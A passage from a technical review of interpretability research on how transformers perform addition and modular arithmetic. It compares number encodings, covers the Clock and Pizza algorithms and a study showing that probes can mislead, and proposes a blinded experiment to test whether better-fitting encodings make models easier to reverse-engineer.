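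In their 2026 paper on output supervision, Baeumel and colleagues summarize this as three pathways in models with multi-digit tokens and only one in models with single-digit tokens. This is simpler than the original results, which describe one dominant group and a smaller, shorter-lived one in Gemma. The researchers also tested only the hundreds group by swapping, and swapping 70–90% of the neurons shows little about which of them matter. The equals sign is also only the first of Gemma's three passes. The tens and units groups may appear in the later passes, when Gemma produces those digits, in which case it would have three pathways at different times.

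The comparison also includes only one model with single-digit tokens, Gemma, which differs from Llama and OLMo in much more than its tokenizer. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, because a pretrained model uses the same tokens for input and output, so nobody can tell which of the two causes the difference.

The general route that numbers take through the network doesn't seem to depend on how they are tokenized. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, studied expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2) in Qwen2.5-14B, whose model family uses single-digit tokens. In this model too, attention heads bring the numbers to the last position and late MLPs produce the result. For some expressions, the intermediate result (4 in this example) appears at that position before the final result (7).

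### Sums longer than one token

Nearly all these studies of how models add used sums whose answer is a single token. This simplifies the analysis, because the model has to compute the whole answer in one pass at one position. But it also leaves out most of what makes long addition hard, because the model doesn't have to find matching tokens among several or work out a carry from tokens whose sum it hasn't written yet. The errors at token boundaries in longer sums arise in these skipped steps.

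Short sums may not require the same arithmetic as longer ones. Models trained from scratch learned usable remainders much more reliably from sums that spanned several tokens than from sums that fit in one token. A pretrained model has seen both kinds, along with dates, prices and page numbers, so a circuit found on one-token sums may have developed mainly for something else. For models with single-digit tokens, Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that the Clock algorithm would need extra steps to combine the digits.

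The swap experiment from *Modular Arithmetic* would work on longer sums. In Llama 3, the answer to 123,347 + 214,231 is two tokens, 337 and 578. Changing 347 to 847 makes the answer 338,078, because the lower tokens now total 1,078 and 1 carries into the higher ones. A researcher could copy groups of neurons from the second sum into the first just before the model writes 337. Any group that changes the output to 338 would contain the carry.

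## Are models with better-fitting encodings easier to reverse-engineer?

Researchers understand some small addition models far better than they understand arithmetic in pretrained language models, and encoding may be part of the reason. Coupled labels, reversed output and single-digit tokens each bring a transformer's task closer to written addition. A model trained on such an encoding may learn a simpler algorithm that researchers can identify more easily. No published study appears to have tested this directly.

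The hypothesis is that a better-fitting encoding leads a model to learn a simpler algorithm, and that simpler algorithms are easier to reverse-engineer. Either claim can be true without the other. An encoding may allow a simple algorithm that training doesn't find. For instance, reversing the output shortens the RASP-L program for addition, but a trained model may run a different program. A model may also use a simple algorithm that researchers miss because they are looking for a different one.

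### What would count as easier

Researchers could measure ease in at least five ways:

- Size: how few components can reproduce the model's answers on their own.
- Prediction: the share of the model's outputs, wrong answers included, that the explanation predicts.
- Intervention: the share of patches that change the output in the way the explanation predicts.
- Agreement: the share of models with different random starting weights that fit the same explanation.
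- Length: how well an explanation based on short numbers predicts the model's output on longer ones.

Size means little without a baseline, such as the random set of components that Quirke and colleagues used. The result also depends on the task. In two of their models that both add and subtract, the mapped components retained 89% and 92% of the accuracy on addition. With the same encoding, they retained 19% to 66% on subtraction, depending on the model and the sign of the answer. Quirke and colleagues report that further analysis closed this gap.

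If a model is almost always right, its correct answers are weak evidence for any one explanation, because every valid algorithm for addition predicts the same answers. An explanation is easier to test if it can be run by itself. *Assign and Add* describes a circuit for adding modulo 59, and running only that circuit on every pair of numbers gave the correct answer 99.94% of the time. Errors are better for distinguishing between rival explanations. For example, a one-layer model's wrong answers on cascades gave a clue to how far ahead it looked.

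A single intervention score can hide large differences within one model. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, patching a column's own slot worked far better for column 3 than for column 4.

How closely separately trained models match depends on how detailed the explanation is. Quirke and Barez trained a second one-layer model with a different seed, a different optimizer and an extra plus sign at the start of each answer. It used the same subtasks as the first and failed on the same carry cascades. Kruthoff found the same division between adding and carrying in two-layer and three-layer models over a range of settings. The models that Quirke and colleagues studied also use the same steps, but the heads that perform them differ between models.

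### The evidence for each encoding

| Encoding | What researchers found inside | Bearing on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain order | Quirke and colleagues found every step of an exact algorithm in all 27 accurate models that could add | Against |
| Reversed output | *Shattered Compositionality* reports that models learned the highest digit first | Against a simple version |
| Index hints | No published circuit for addition | Open |
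| Coupled labels | Attention in a one-layer model matched the circuit that Cho and colleagues built by hand | For, but without patching |
| Abacus embeddings | No published circuit | Open |
| Separators | *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* located carry signals by patching, but the model without spaces barely learned the task | For, but the comparison is unequal |
| Single-digit tokens | With the lowest digit first, Baeumel and colleagues could read only the digit the model was about to write | For, but from probes alone |
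| Multi-digit tokens | Studies of pretrained models produced several competing accounts | For, but these models are much larger |

The plain-order models are the clearest counterexample. Their digit order is the reverse of the order in which people carry, yet their explanation is the most thoroughly tested of any for the addition models covered here. They also used single-digit tokens, so the same study is evidence against the hypothesis on digit order but for it on token size. Studies throughout the literature combine encoding choices in this way, which makes it hard to attribute a result to any one of them.

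A defender could reply that these models have their own simple algorithm, which runs from left to right. Perhaps an encoding helps whenever it suits some short algorithm, even one that people don't use on paper. This version fits the evidence better but is harder to refute. If researchers decide what an encoding suits only after seeing which algorithm the model learned, every successful explanation will confirm it.

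The order in which models learn reversed digits counts against another part of the hypothesis, that a matching format leads a model to learn the steps of written addition in order. Models also learn the higher digits first in standard addition, according to *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024). The trained model may still work column by column.

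### What else could explain the pattern

When a model fails to learn arithmetic with a given encoding, it has no working algorithm to explain. For example, researchers could hardly have found a working carry mechanism in the multiplication model without spaces. Bai and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because their model learned to multiply without separators and they could still describe how it did so. Spaces may therefore help a model learn the task without making the trained model much easier to explain.

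Some encodings also leave the network less to compute. The spaced multiplication model reached 100% within 13,000 training steps when it was allowed to write out its intermediate steps. The researchers left this version out of their analysis because the calculation would then be in the text rather than inside the network. Coupled labels similarly reduce the work of aligning digits. Models with such encodings may be easier to explain simply because they do less.

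Model size is another possible explanation. Models with coupled labels can add with a single layer, while the pretrained models with multi-digit tokens have billions of parameters. A smaller network has fewer components to search, whatever its encoding. But the plain-order networks can still be reverse-engineered with two or three layers, so going from one layer to two probably matters less than going from a small model to a pretrained one.

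Researchers may also mistake the algorithm they expect for the one the model uses. If a model outputs digits in reverse order, the obvious guess is written addition, and an attention map that highlights the right digits can look like confirmation. Quirke and colleagues tried to guard against this by discarding earlier accounts that failed their controls, but their automated search still tested only for steps they had defined.

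### An expected algorithm that the model didn't use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how convincing a wrong explanation can look. They trained transformers to convert one digit of a number into another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 at the right, the model must output

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

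For example, 653 is 1215 in base 8, so the digit in position 2 is 2. The formula suggests computing this digit by dividing 653 by 8² = 64 to get about 10.2, rounding down to 10, and taking the remainder after dividing by 8, which is 2. A researcher would expect to find these intermediate results inside the model.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer models with different seeds on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were missing from the training data.

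Linear probes found all the expected quantities. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. At the position of the digit $D$, the probes scored 1.00 for $B^D$ after the first layer and, two layers later, 0.96 for the quotient $N/B^D$, both before and after rounding. Near the end of the network, they predicted the answer from the output positions with a score of 0.94. Predicting the quantities directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$ gave scores of only 0.25 to 0.50, so simple correlations alone don't explain the probes' scores. The quantities appeared in roughly the order expected from the formula.

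There was already one reason for doubt, because probes could read the intermediate quantities fairly well from networks with random weights, in some cases almost as well as from trained ones. Even an untrained network can mix its inputs in ways that make such quantities readable.

Darade and Thorat tested what the model uses by blocking the output positions from attending to the position of $D$. Accuracy was 99.75% when they blocked this attention in the last six layers and 91% when they blocked it in the last eight. It fell to 35% when they also blocked it in the second layer. The most important information therefore leaves the $D$ position early, before the quotient is most readable there.

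The researchers then used activation patching to identify that information. They ran the model on one problem but let the output positions read the $D$ position from another. If this position passed on the quotient, swapping in a problem with a different number should change the answer. For instance, replacing 653 with 400 makes the quotient 6.25, which would change the answer from 2 to 6. But the model always kept its original answer when the problems differed only in the number or only in the base. When they differed only in the digit position, it gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient can therefore be read from the $D$ position, but the output positions take only the value of $D$ from it.

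A search for the important attention routes led to the same conclusion. Accuracy was still 93.4% when only about a fifth of the possible connections were kept. Information about the number, the base and the digit position reached the output positions along mostly separate routes and was combined there. The search found 18 routes across the three models, and 17 of them appeared in all three.

Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the model may still carry out something like the formula there. The measures of ease clearly disagree in this case, because the circuit is small and nearly identical across seeds, but researchers still don't know which algorithm it implements. The study used one number format, so it doesn't compare encodings. But it weakens the evidence for coupled labels and single-digit tokens, which rests on attention maps and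 probes, relative to the evidence from patching in plain-order models.

### One encoding, different algorithms

The encoding alone may not determine which algorithm a model learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, where 40 + 30 gives 11. Each number was one token, so the task had no columns or carries. They concluded that networks with the same data and encoding learned two different algorithms.

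Both algorithms place the numbers on circles. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between their points. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line. This is harder when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre.

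The algorithms therefore give different scores to a possible answer $c$. With $w = 2\pi k/59$, where the whole number $k$ sets the spacing on the circle, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on the difference between the two numbers. In a network whose attention gave every token a fixed, equal weight, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores for each of three circles. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so a formula can look good on this measure until it is compared with a better one.

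A network with ordinary attention behaved more like the Clock. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other, and wider networks needed stronger attention to use the Clock. Both kinds answered every test question correctly. Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had number vectors arranged in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Depth can evidently change what researchers find even when the encoding stays the same, so comparisons between one-layer and deeper addition models are less reliable.

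McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this split in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Neurons with the same period raise the scores of a set of candidate answers that includes the right one. Combining several periods identifies the right answer, much as a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last digit.

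Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They grouped neurons by period and compared 703 trained networks. In the first MLP layer, both kinds of transformer formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, as in the Pizza. The disc also appeared in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. The conclusion assumes that each first-layer neuron responds to one wave for each input number, as the group had found in earlier tests. The two 2025 papers share most of their authors, so neither is an independent check on the other.

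The way numbers entered the network made a difference in both papers. A network without attention formed the disc when it received the sum of the two number vectors, but formed a torus, the surface of a ring, when it received them side by side. McCracken and colleagues also discuss simple networks with one hidden layer that received each number as a separate on/off input. For a modulus of 59, these networks used all 29 possible periods. They used far fewer when they received learned number vectors instead. So the input format can change the number of periods a network uses even if the abstract algorithm stays the same.

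If the revision is right, *The Clock and the Pizza* is weaker evidence that one encoding leads to several algorithms. Researchers who examined some of the same networks counted two algorithms in 2023 and one in 2025. Before comparing encodings, they would need to agree on how much two circuits can differ and still count as the same algorithm.

### An experiment that could decide it

The following design is an original proposal, not taken from any of these studies. It crosses three choices in a single architecture:

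| Choice | Closer to written addition | Further from it |
|---|---|---|
| Digit order | Reversed output | Plain order |
| Token size | One digit | Three digits |
| Position labels | Coupled | Ordinary, with a random start |

This gives eight encodings, so ten successful seeds for each would require 80 models. Every model would have two layers and four heads, since one layer isn't enough for accurate addition in plain order. All would share one vocabulary containing the numbers 0 to 999, as in the experiments by Baeumel and colleagues, so that token size doesn't change the size of the network. For three-digit tokens, reversal would change the order of the tokens but not the order of the digits within each token.

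The models would all train on the same sums of zero-padded numbers with up to 12 digits, including many with carry cascades, both through single columns that total 9 and through three-digit groups that total 999. Researchers would save each model when it first reaches 99% exact match on a test set with many cascades, and again at 99.9%, and compare encodings only at the same accuracy level. They would count a model that never reaches the required accuracy as a training failure and report the failure rate separately. This would avoid mistaking difficulty in learning an encoding for difficulty in explaining the trained model.

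The analysts would see each model's number format, but they would not know that the study compares encodings or which formats the hypothesis favours. Each analyst would receive models in random order and spend at most 20 hours on each one, or about one working year for 80 models. For every model, the analyst would submit a program that predicts the model's answers, its errors and the effect of any patch from an agreed list. A separate team would then run patches that the analyst has not seen.

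Some of the models should be decoys with hand-written weights, so that the organizers already know their algorithms. A few of these decoys should add correctly without working column by column. If analysts still report that they add column by column, the analysts' explanations of the trained models deserve less trust.

The main result would be the share of patches whose effects an analyst's program predicts correctly, compared with the share for a program that always predicts no change. Tests on 24-digit sums would show whether the explanations also hold for longer sums. An explanation that correctly predicts how a model fails there should score as well as one that correctly predicts success. The organizers would decide in advance what counts as the same algorithm, for example the same steps in the same order, regardless of which heads perform them.

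The hypothesis would pass if moving each of the three choices closer to written addition, with the other two held fixed, raised the main score by at least 10 percentage points. The gain would have to hold across seeds without worsening predictions of errors or of answers to longer sums. The hypothesis would fail if the experiment were precise enough to rule out a gain of that size, or if the plain-order models scored higher. If models with better-fitting encodings had fewer components but their explanations predicted the effects of patches no better, the models would be smaller but not better understood.

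A mixed result seems more likely, given how well researchers have explained the plain-order models. Coupled labels might help while digit order makes little difference. Separate scores for patches that test alignment and patches that test carrying would then show whether the labels make the whole algorithm easier to identify or just remove one step that researchers have to explain.
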